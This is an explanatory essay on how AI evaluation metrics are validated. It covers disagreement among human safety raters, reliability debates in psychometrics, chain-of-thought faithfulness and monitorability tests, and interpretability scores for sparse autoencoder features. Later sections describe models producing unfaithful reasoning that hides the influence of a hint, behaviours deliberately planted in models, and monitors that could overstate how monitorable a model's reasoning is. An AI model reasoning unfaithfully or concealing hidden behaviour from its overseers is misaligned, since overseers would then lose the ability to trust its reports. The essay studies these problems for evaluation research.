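The objection is still partly right. Someone has to decide which rival explanations are worth testing, and a developer who wants a good result has an incentive to pick weak ones. Two careful reviewers could look at the same evidence and stop investigating at different points. The evidence may also show that something is wrong without showing what to do about it. SummEval's two panels clearly measured different things, but an overseer cannot tell from the ratings alone which panel to trust.

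## The view that disagreement among people is information

SummEval's experts and crowdworkers rated the same summaries very differently, but when raters disagree about an item, there is not always a right answer. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) gives the example of a policy that prohibits "offensive language" but does not specify whether that includes quotation for educational purposes. Suppose a history lesson quotes a slur. One careful rater marks the lesson unsafe because it contains the word, and another marks it safe because it condemns the word. Neither has misapplied the policy. Even if someone rewrote the policy, the two might still disagree about whether teaching justifies printing the word.

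Instructions can fail to settle an answer because the task is ambiguous or vague. The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task ambiguous when it lacks the context needed to work out what the speaker meant, and vague when it depends on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

Pooling the ratings hides all this. If seven of ten raters clear the history lesson, a majority vote records it as safe, the same label given to a cake recipe that all ten cleared. The researcher then marks an automated judge wrong for flagging the lesson, although the policy permits that reading. The researcher has in effect added a clause about quotation to the policy without meaning to.

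### Forced choice and response sets

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for items on which a rater could consider more than one rating correct or reasonable. Validation studies often use forced choice, in which each rater must pick one option. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to mark every option they find reasonable, and the marked options form the rater's response set.

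To see what forced choice loses, suppose that a share $u$ of raters would accept only "unsafe" for a text, and a share $b$ would accept either "safe" or "unsafe". When they have to choose, a fraction $f$ of the second group picks "unsafe". Then:

$$\text{share choosing ``unsafe''} = u + fb \qquad\qquad \text{share accepting ``unsafe''} = u + b$$

A researcher who collects forced choices sees only the first total and cannot work out $u$ and $b$ from it. Here are two invented texts, with $f$ at a quarter:

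| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "safe" | 70% | 10% |
| Accept only "unsafe" | 30% | 10% |
| Accept either | 0% | 80% |
| Choose "unsafe" when forced | 30% | 30% |
| Accept "unsafe" | 30% | 90% |
| Accept "safe" | 70% | 90% |

Raters have firm and opposing views of Text 1, while most of them could go either way on Text 2. Forced choice gives 30% for both texts, so they look identical, and hiring more raters would only make that estimate more precise.

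The researcher then has to aggregate the ratings. A majority vote on the forced choices labels both texts safe, and the share of "unsafe" votes is 0.3 for both. With response sets, the researcher can count a label as acceptable if, say, at least half the raters accept it. Text 1 then has one acceptable label and Text 2 has two. The researcher can also keep the shares in the last two rows and compare them with a judge's response sets for the same question.

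### How two judges can swap places

Suppose a developer is choosing between two automated judges and has 100 labelled texts. The policy clearly settles 60 of them. The other 40 are borderline, so raters would accept either label, but they nearly always choose "safe" when they have to pick one. Judge A also tends to call borderline texts safe, and Judge B tends to call them unsafe.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
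|---|---|---|
| Correct on clear texts (of 60) | 48 | 57 |
| Matches the forced choice on borderline texts (of 40) | 36 | 12 |
| **Score against forced choices** | **84** | **69** |
| Gives an acceptable label on borderline texts (of 40) | 40 | 40 |
| **Score against response sets** | **88** | **97** |

Judge A scores 15 points higher than Judge B when both are measured against forced choices, but 9 points lower when they are measured against response sets. Judge B is the better judge wherever the policy gives a definite answer. Judge A's lead came entirely from settling borderline cases the way the raters did, which could also make a judge appear better than individual people on contested texts.

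Random error in the labels would normally have left the better judge with the higher score. But raters and judges both have habits for settling borderline cases, and these habits can raise one judge's score relative to another's.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect with 11 real rating tasks and 9 commercial language models. Judges selected by forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though this maximum may not be typical. The researchers measured performance against decisions based on people's response sets, so the result will mainly persuade someone who already accepts response sets as the better standard.

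Response sets can be too lenient. In the example, a judge could label all 40 borderline texts at random without penalty. It could also flag the borderline texts from one developer's model and clear those from another's, which would bias any comparison between the two models. A developer who wants to compare models should therefore check that the judge treats similar borderline texts alike.

### Safety labels from a large and varied panel

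Most annotation projects have only three to five raters per conversation, too few to show whether disagreement has a pattern. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the US rate the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. They kept every rating from the remaining 104, along with each rater's gender, age group and race or ethnicity. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other expert raters verified the label.

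The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the conversations. With so many raters, random mistakes can change the majority only when the vote is close. Most of the disagreement also ran in one direction, with the expert saying "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations and the reverse in only 4%. The two groups were evidently applying different standards. The experts came from the team that writes guidelines for raters, so their labels may be better evidence of the policy's intended meaning, while the crowd's labels may be closer to what users think.

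The majority label also depends on who is on the panel. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in each age group, but the final panel had 49 members of Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older raters. If 32 of the Generation Z raters and 40% of each of the other two groups called a conversation safe, the majority vote would be "safe", by 54 to 50. If the three groups were weighted equally, the same votes would come to only 48% safe, and the label would change.

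Which group of raters agrees most depends on how agreement is measured. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other racial or ethnic groups did on a standard measure of inter-rater reliability, but White raters agreed most when the measure was the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

Oesterling and colleagues tried to find out why raters chose these labels. They used a language model to record which concepts appeared in each DICES conversation, such as a user asking for advice or a chatbot changing the subject. They then used an algorithm to search for short combinations of concepts that predicted when a given rater would answer "unsafe". This produced a list of rules for each rater, so researchers can compare one rater's rules with another's.

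They first tested the method on AI annotators. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the rules they recovered reflected the difference. On two other datasets, their models predicted only 71% to 83% of the labels that five language models gave.

Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority vote within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat. The chatbot responded warmly and asked if the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters labelled this unsafe, but raters with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

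These differences may reflect values, but they could also come from what people know about medicine or how they read the instructions. Oesterling and colleagues make no causal claims about demographic identity, and they acknowledge that their rules show what annotators disagree on but not why.

### Mistakes, unclear instructions and differing values

Oesterling and colleagues compared individual raters' rules with rules fitted to the expert labels and found that some of the disagreement came from raters' mistakes. Raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's response, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded safely.

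Other raters marked responses unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Some objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called these responses safe, but the policy did not clearly settle either case, and a friendly question can encourage a user to continue.

The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause, but a majority vote treats every case the same way. Better training can help raters who misunderstood the task, and unclear instructions need rewriting. If people understand the instructions but hold different values, someone has to decide how much weight each view should get.

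A researcher needs more than one label per rater to tell the causes apart. These checks would help:

| Check | Rater mistake | Unclear instructions | Differing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same rater again later | A slip often disappears, but a misunderstanding persists | Answer may change | Answer usually stays the same |
| Let raters mark every acceptable label | Often one label, and the wrong one | Often several labels | Often one label, which varies between raters |
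| Include texts that the instructions clearly settle | Errors appear | Few errors | Few errors |
| Clarify the instructions, then ask for both the correct label and the rater's own opinion | Errors fall if the rater had misunderstood | Correct labels converge | Opinions still differ |

For the third check, a researcher could include a polite refusal of a violent request. Someone who marks the refusal unsafe is probably rating the user rather than the refusal. In the last check, raters give two answers because they may follow a rule they disagree with. If a researcher asked only for the label that the new instructions require, agreement would rise and the data would no longer show the difference in values.

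Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design. Demographic information alone is not enough to do this, because members of a group may share a value, a piece of knowledge or a misunderstanding.

The causes of disagreement can also overlap. Oesterling and colleagues point out that a policy that AI systems should encourage freedom and equality is unclear, but that anyone who clarifies it has to choose whose understanding of those values should prevail.

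### One composite or several criteria

Some disagreement arises because the word "unsafe" covers many different complaints. Personnel psychologists have long argued about whether to combine the parts of job performance into one composite criterion or keep them separate. Evidence that performance has several dimensions prompted the debate, which Gottfredson traces through articles from the 1950s to the 1970s.

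An employer with one vacancy eventually needs a single ranking, which is a reason to combine measures of performance into a composite score. But two workers with opposite strengths can have the same total, and a test that predicts one part of the work may not predict another. A composite also needs weights, and Gottfredson concludes that choosing a criterion is ultimately a judgment about how highly the organisation values different types of performance.

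Each rater in DICES answered 16 questions, on matters ranging from serious physical harm to the promotion of brands, and Aroyo and colleagues set the rater's overall label to "unsafe" if any answer was "yes". If one rater objected to misinformation and another to bias, their overall labels would match even though their reasons differed.

The rule also magnifies small mistakes. Suppose a rater wrongly answers "yes" to a question 2% of the time and these errors are independent. The chance of at least one false "yes" across 16 questions about a harmless conversation is $1 - 0.98^{16}$, or about 28%. Some apparent disagreement about safety could therefore come from slips on individual questions.

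Scoring each criterion separately can show which ones produce inconsistent judgments. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models judge chatbot responses on six yes-or-no criteria, including whether the response was safe, gave warnings and took account of the user's culture. They translated each response into five languages to see whether a judge would give the same verdicts. When the chatbot was advising on regulated subjects such as finance or helping with automated decisions, judges were generally most consistent about criteria with explicit signs in the text, such as warnings, and least consistent about cultural sensitivity. These results concern AI judges, so they do not show how much people would disagree on the same criteria.

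A developer who has to choose one model can combine separate ratings at the end, with weights that anyone can inspect and change. Someone with only the composite cannot recover the separate ratings.

### Whether differences between raters are error

The usual correction for unreliability treats all disagreement between raters as error. Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, object that much of it is systematic. Two supervisors may see different parts of a job or care about different things, and they would still disagree no matter how often they repeated their ratings. Murphy and DeShon conclude that the correlation between raters can be higher or lower than the true reliability, and that psychologists should not use it as a reliability coefficient.

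The objection can change a corrected result considerably. Suppose that the variance in one rater's labels has three independent parts: an opinion shared with other raters, $\sigma_T^2$, that rater's own stable view of particular texts, $\sigma_V^2$, and random error, $\sigma_e^2$. If every rater labels the same texts:

$$r_{\text{between raters}} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{same rater}} = \frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_V^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

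Suppose the parts are 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Two raters then correlate at 0.52, while a single rater who labels the texts twice has a correlation of 0.80 between the two attempts. The earlier metric had a correlation of 0.45 with one rater, which becomes 0.62 when corrected using the first figure and 0.50 when corrected using the second. Both results are right under these assumptions, because 0.62 is the metric's correlation with the opinion the raters share and 0.50 is its correlation with what a single rater consistently thinks.

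In *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability* (2000), Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones defend the usual correction. They argue that Murphy and DeShon confuse reliability with validity, and that the traditional models can handle measurement error that isn't random. They say that if the objection were correct, psychologists would have no appropriate measurement model for ratings or for much else, and meaningful research would be impossible. In *Progress in psychometrics* (2000), Murphy and DeShon reply that the field no longer treats reliability and validity as wholly separate, and that a measurement model should reflect how people produce ratings.

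Schmidt and colleagues are right that a stable difference between raters may still be worthless, such as a supervisor's lasting dislike of a worker. Murphy and DeShon's point matters most when raters hold different, defensible views, because the usual correction then estimates a metric's agreement with an average view that few of them may hold. Gottfredson offers a way to reconcile these positions. Generalizability theory estimates how much variation comes from raters, occasions and other sources, and the researcher decides which sources count as error based on how people will use the scores.

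Vishnubhotla and colleagues' data show why a researcher should measure stable disagreement separately from noise. On regulated advice and automated decisions, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most responses unsafe, explaining that language models should not give such advice, while the other five judges were far more permissive. Haiku's safety verdicts had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58 across languages, the highest among the five judges whose verdicts varied. Its disagreement with the others therefore seems to reflect a fairly stable policy. But its raw agreement across languages was only 80%, so translation alone changed some verdicts. Taking a majority vote of the six judges would discard both this policy and the noise.

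### Thresholds and facts

A developer who has a full record of disagreement still has to decide whether to block a response. Suppose that a share $p$ of people would find the response harmful, that showing it to one of them does harm $h$, and that withholding it from anyone else has a cost $c$. Blocking does less damage when:

$$p\,h > (1-p)\,c \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{c}{c+h}$$

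If allowing something is four times as bad for a person who finds it harmful as blocking it is for a person who doesn't, the developer should block anything that more than 20% of people would find harmful. A majority vote uses a threshold of 50%, which makes sense only if the two are equally bad. The developer cannot determine from the ratings how bad each one is.

Even with response sets, the developer also has to decide whether to block texts that people consider definitely unsafe or those they could reasonably call unsafe. With a threshold of 20%, the developer would block Text 1 from the earlier table in either case, because 30% of raters accept only "unsafe". The developer would block Text 2 only in the second case, because 10% of raters insist that it is unsafe but 90% would accept that label.

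Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that the system flags any response that would concern at least one of these groups. This protects people whose objections the majority would outvote, but it can only make a policy stricter, so it doesn't help a group that wants fewer texts flagged. Aroyo and colleagues cite research on how annotators' bias against African American English spreads to hate-speech detectors, and speakers of that dialect might well prefer a system that flags less.

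Some questions have an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's perspective, such as whether a neuron is active on a given word, which software can record. If two of Oikarinen and colleagues' workers disagree about whether a photograph shows a lizard, one of them is almost certainly wrong, and accepting both answers would preserve the mistake. But an explanation of a neuron can be vague, and people might reasonably differ on whether "brand" belongs under "words related to reputation". Response sets would help with that judgment, but not with deciding whether the neuron was active.

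Harm labels often mix facts with values. Whether a set of instructions would produce a working toxin is a question of chemistry, and an even split among raters mostly shows that many of them don't know the answer. But informed people can disagree about how much risk to accept to help chemistry students. A developer could ask chemists the first question and a broad panel the second, instead of asking everyone whether the text is "unsafe".

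## The view that test cases with known answers should replace human labels

Software records whether a neuron was active on a word, so people don't have to judge it. Some researchers want to check metrics against known answers like this wherever people cannot see what the metric is meant to measure. They build test cases with constructed ground truth, meaning that the right answer follows from how they built the case, and then check whether the metric gives that answer.

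Test cases with known answers avoid several problems with human panels. If a researcher deletes a step from a chain of thought, the step is missing whether or not a reader notices. Researchers can also make as many examples of a rare failure as they need. And because the right answers don't come from people judging the same text the metric scores, an alarming tone that sways both the people and the metric cannot inflate the result. But the answers assigned to the cases have to be correct, and the cases have to resemble those the metric will be used on.

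### Damaging good reasoning

Emmons and colleagues began with a chain of thought that solved a chemistry problem and that a person had judged perfect. They made it less and less legible by adding flowery language, then nonsense, and finally random characters. They reduced coverage by removing more and more of the working, until the chain only stated an intention to solve the problem. They used these examples to improve the judge's prompt, so the judge's eventual success on them is weak evidence that it works elsewhere.

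They then damaged a larger set of chains from difficult questions that a model had answered correctly. They encoded some chains, rewrote some in an invented language, and switched languages every few words in others. From the rest they removed random paragraphs, the step that a model had identified as important, or the entire text. Undamaged chains scored close to 100% on both legibility and coverage. Garbled chains scored between 0% and 50% on legibility. Removing reasoning lowered the coverage score but often left legibility high. This is discriminant evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense, because a judge with only one general impression of quality would have lowered both scores.

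The design establishes whether a score should rise or fall, but not by how much. Nobody knows what a chain should score with two paragraphs removed, and those paragraphs may have been redundant.

The damage was also much cruder than the differences the judge must detect in practice. The five reasoning models that Emmons and colleagues graded all averaged between 95% and 100% on both measures. A judge that recognises gibberish may still miss a chain that leaves out a single awkward motive. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that models may produce illegible or incomplete reasoning in ways nobody has seen yet, and that their scores could then overstate how monitorable a model is.

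### Giving two models different reasons for the same answer

To build a test of faithfulness, a researcher has to know why a model gave its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, get this knowledge by editing the model. For a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one copy to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons, so the explanation that Rihanna is a researcher is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

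A good faithfulness metric, applied to the first copy, should give the "researcher" explanation a higher score than the "lawyer" explanation. For each of $n$ questions, let $M_i$ be the copy under test, $u_i$ the explanation that matches its edit, and $v_i$ the explanation that matches the other copy's edit. The causal diagnosticity of a metric $F$ is the share of questions on which it prefers the right explanation:

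$$D(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[F(u_i; M_i) > F(v_i; M_i)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A metric that scored explanations at random would get about 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on fact-checking, analogies, counting and multi-step reasoning. In one counting question, a model has to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. If an edit makes countertops fruit and grapes furniture, the answer is still two. These are the results on two of the tasks for the metrics that apply to chains of thought, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model:

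| What the metric does | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chain short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Replaces the chain with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Inserts mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Paraphrases the chain | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Compares which input words drive the answer and the explanation | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

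No metric was significantly better than chance on every task with both models. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight comparisons, but significantly so in only five. No metric had a significant result on multi-step reasoning.

The reversals between models may be more worrying than the low averages. The metric that replaces the chain with dots picked the right explanation 82% of the time with Qwen but only 28% with Gemma. A developer can't correct for a metric that is backwards on some models and not others, as they could if it were always backwards. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting a chain short can leave a fragment unlike anything the model normally reads. The answer may then change because the input is strange, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

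Two other metrics, which apply to explanations written after the answer, scored between 0 and 0.08, probably largely because of ties. Both metrics give coarse scores, so they will often rate the two explanations equally, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Zaman and Srivastava also compared two versions of the dots metric on Qwen's fact-checking, and diagnosticity was 0.008 with the two-valued version and 0.82 with the continuous one.

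The test also depends on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by comparing how likely each explanation was under the edited model, where the matching one should be more likely. It nearly always was on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies, where the edits had to replace the capitals of well-known countries with false ones. The supposedly right answers on analogies may therefore often have been wrong, so a low score on that task is only weak evidence against a metric.

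A later paper by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness* (2026), also used test cases built to have known answers. According to Angdembay and colleagues, it reports that metrics based on altering the chain of thought ranked explanations worse than chance.

### Scoring explanations against recorded activations

Automated interpretability scores apply the same idea to explanations of neurons and features. Once someone has proposed an explanation, anyone can run the network on more text and record where the feature is active. An explanation implies predictions about those activations, so no panel has to say whether it sounds right. A language model still has to turn the explanation into predictions, by simulation, detection or fuzzing. Suppose that the explanation is "words for deadlines" and one test passage contains the words "send the form by Friday":

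| Method | What the language model predicts | How the researcher scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | An activation for each token, such as a high number for "Friday" and zero for "form" | Correlation with the recorded activations, over all tokens in all passages |
| Detection | Whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage | Accuracy across active and inactive passages |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens, such as "Friday", fit the explanation | Accuracy across rightly and wrongly marked passages |

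*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used detection to score descriptions of features. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description based on up to 15 passages on which the feature was most active. A second copy of the model then read the description and 100 test passages, and judged which passages activated the feature. Half of them did, to varying degrees, and the other half were random passages that did not. The score was the share of passages it classified correctly, so guessing would get about 50%.

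These scores still depend on the language model's competence. If the model fails to recognize "COB" as "close of business", a good explanation about deadlines will get a lower score.

### Scores earned without the explanation

A test built from correct activations can still be flawed if the activations are turned into test items badly. Chen's rule, which counts marked tokens, beat the language models at fuzzing by 0.969 to 0.838 because the software that built the tests revealed the answers.

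In a passage that activates the feature, the software marks each token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest. In an inactive passage, it marks a fixed number of random tokens, equal to the average number of tokens with any activation in the activating passages, rounded up. More tokens have some activation than reach the 30% threshold, so inactive passages usually have more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in active passages.

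Chen gave the rule the fixed number of marks for each test. The rule answers "no" if a passage has exactly that many marks and "yes" otherwise. Knowing the number is a considerable advantage, so Chen also tried a second rule without it. The second rule answers "yes" if a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the test. On 500 new features, the second rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On a small set of tests for another model, Gemma 2, the result was inconclusive.

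Simulation tests can also leak the answer through token position. The stored passages are 17 tokens long, and 91% of the active ones have their highest activation on the middle token. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations.

Chen proposes a stricter test of whether a score says anything about an explanation. Let $S$ be the best score that any rule can reach on the same items without the explanation. Let $e$ be the real explanation and $\tilde{e}$ a shuffled one, which belongs to a different feature. The score counts as evidence about the explanation only if:

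$$\text{score}(e) > S \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{score}(\tilde{e}) \le S$$

A scorer that relies on how the items were built will do about as well with the wrong explanation as with the right one. Chen tested for this on fresh passages, cut so that the highest activation could fall anywhere. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed options, had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019, so both models were evidently using the explanations.

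The language models in the stored tests may not have used the shortcut either. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that active and inactive passages had the same pattern of marks, and the counting rule then did no better than chance. One of the original language models had almost the same score as before, with a change of only 0.001. It therefore had some other way of getting the answers, which no one could have known from its original score alone.

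Chen also checked whether such giveaways change how features rank. In a test with rules set in advance, Jev ranked features fairly similarly on the stored and fresh passages (Spearman correlation 0.73). Its ranking on the stored passages correlated less (0.51) with the middle-token rule's ranking. These results are only mildly reassuring about published rankings, because the same test detected no harm in any of 200 attempts when Chen planted a middle-token clue in half of the features.

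### Explanations that are too broad

Researchers can also check a metric by adding errors to a correct set of labels. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) start with labels showing which inputs contain the concept that a neuron responds to. One test deletes half the labels at random, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The other adds as many false labels as there are true ones, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. Both changes make the labels fit the neuron less well, so the metric's score should fall.

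The tests used real neurons in vision and language models and simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test. Only 5 of 18 metrics passed: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, and three measures that penalise both missed inputs and false matches.

Balanced accuracy failed because it fell noticeably for only 54% of real neurons when the researchers added false labels. Correlation also failed when half the test inputs came from those that activated the neuron most strongly, the sampling method OpenAI used to score its simulations. With such a sample, correlation fell for only 60% of real neurons.

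The cause is that most neurons and features are rarely active. Take the earlier neuron, which is active on 50 of the 60 pictures of poodles in a collection of 50,000, and suppose that the language model applies every explanation perfectly:

| Explanation | Balanced accuracy | Correlation with activation |
|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Dog | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Animal | 0.78 | 0.04 |

A detection test with 50 active and 50 random inactive pictures estimates the middle column. Only about six of the random pictures would show a dog, so the explanation "dog" would score around 94% even though the neuron is inactive for more than 99% of dogs. The researcher could add inactive pictures that are close to the explanation, such as other breeds, or estimate the correlation over the whole collection.

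Oikarinen and colleagues also tested metrics on neurons whose meaning they already knew. Each neuron in the last layer of an image classifier is trained to represent one class, such as a species of bird. The researchers paired neurons like these with right and wrong explanations and measured how consistently each metric ranked the right pairs first, on a scale from roughly 0 (guessing) to 1. Ordinary correlation did best, at 0.88. Recall, which people measure when they rate only the inputs that activate a neuron most, reached 0.67, and correlation on the unrepresentative sample reached 0.66.

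This constructed ground truth is unusually clear because the right explanation comes from the training objective. Neurons deeper inside a network may respond to several things at once and have no single right explanation. But if a metric cannot identify the right explanation in the easier case, there is little reason to trust it on deeper neurons.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often treat high interpretability scores as a sign that they have found concepts the network learned. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can be used to test that claim against a known answer. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained sparse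 autoencoders on the original and randomised models, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explain and score 100 features from each.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower, and an earlier study of one-layer models also found a clear difference. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave a word a new random representation each time it occurred. Fuzzing scores fell nearly to chance, so the metric does respond when the input has no consistent structure.

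The explanations of the random networks may well have been correct. A random network usually represents the same word the same way each time, so one of its features can pick out the word "Friday" and an explanation can describe that accurately. Features from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while features in trained networks became less tied to specific tokens in later layers. The score can therefore be a poor measure of whether a network has learned anything abstract, even when it fairly measures how well an explanation predicts activations.

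Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder and left the language model intact. A sparse autoencoder assigns each feature a direction and reconstructs the model's activations by adding up the directions of the active features. In one version, they set every direction at random and kept it close to that starting point during training. These features had an average detection score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder.

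That comparison is slightly weaker evidence against the metric than it sounds, because training still shaped parts of the autoencoder. The directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows up to 36% of a direction's squared length to come from training. The part of the autoencoder that decides when each feature is active also trained normally. When the researchers instead froze that part at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Their results show that a high average score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions, but the metric did detect at least one kind of randomness.

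They also built artificial data with known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them, using some directions much more often than others. They trained four types of autoencoder on the data and checked how many of the original directions each one recovered. All four reconstructed the data well, accounting for about 71% of its variance. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A developer who checked only the reconstruction score would have missed this failure.

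In this artificial data, each direction appeared independently of the others, which is unlikely in a real network. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder. That is plausible, but it means the recovery rates are not estimates for real language models.

### Random error in the scores

Knowing the right answer does not make a score reliable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table gives the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 if features keep their relative scores and close to 0 if the differences between them are mostly noise. In each cell, the first figure is for a language model with 160 million parameters and the second for one with 8 billion:

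| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of active passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Some of this instability may reflect real differences between datasets, since a feature for programming syntax should behave differently on computer code and on encyclopedia articles. But scores also changed between two general collections of web text, and differences between datasets can't explain the second row, where only the random choice of passages differed. With simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features from two such draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less.

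Developers often use these scores to compare types of autoencoder. In both models and on every score, the choices in the table together accounted for more of the variation than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Average scores were much steadier than single-feature scores, so comparing averages is safer than listing the best features.

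More testing can reduce this noise, just as more raters can. Detection scores have a reliability of 0.18 for one draw, so by the Spearman-Brown formula a researcher would need to average them over about 14 draws to reach 0.75. For simulation scores, the reliability estimates are below zero, so they give no reason to think that averaging would help.

Stable scores could still be wrong. Chen points out that a giveaway present under every setting adds no variation, so van der Ben and colleagues' method cannot detect it. The rule that counts marks would give the same result for every rewording of an explanation, because it never uses the explanation.

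### Whether built cases resemble natural ones

The main objection to test cases with known answers is that a metric may succeed on artificial failures but miss natural ones. Even success on one set of artificial cases may not carry over to another. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an existing tool that gets a model to describe its own hidden behaviour. The tool's developers had trained it on many models with deliberately planted behaviours. On seven other planted behaviours, its success ranged from nearly perfect to zero. Where it failed completely, it described the wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time.

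Angdembay and colleagues directly compared built and natural cases of unfaithful reasoning. To build cases, they had a model either solve a maths problem normally or take the right answer and write convincing reasoning that led to it. Both versions ended in the same answer, but only the first came from solving the problem.

For the second kind, they used hints. They asked a model a question and, if it answered incorrectly, asked again with a note such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure." They kept the new chain of thought if the model switched to the suggested answer without mentioning the note. For comparison, they used chains of thought from questions the model had answered correctly without help.

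They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate the built unfaithful chains from the genuine ones. If the built cases resembled natural ones, the same probes should also work on the FaithCoT-Bench chains, which experts had labelled. With Llama 3.1, the probes ranked this share of faithful and unfaithful pairs correctly, averaged over the model's layers:

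| Built cases used to train the probe | Labelled chains with wrong answers | Labelled chains with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed justification | 43% | 56% |
| Unmentioned hint | 62% | 56% |

Only the 62% result was significantly better than chance. Probes could detect the instructed cases to some extent in all seven models that Angdembay and colleagues tried, but a detector trained on those cases would have been no use on the expert-labelled chains. With Qwen 2.5, hints on maths problems did not transfer either. Hints on logic puzzles transferred slightly, but that result comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons.

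Question difficulty could instead explain the 62%, since the hint chains came from questions that the model had first got wrong. Angdembay and colleagues therefore trained another probe on the questions alone. This probe could partly separate the hint chains from the genuine ones, but neither it nor a classifier that used only the text of the chains transferred to the expert-labelled chains.

The hint cases are also less certain than they look. When Angdembay and colleagues gave Llama the same questions again without the hint, it solved 59% of them, so some of the switches to the suggested answer may have been luck. They also found that the step-removal metric ranked only 39% of pairs correctly on Llama's hint cases and 25% on Qwen's. But all the genuine chains came from questions the model could answer unaided, and such chains tend to score low on that metric.

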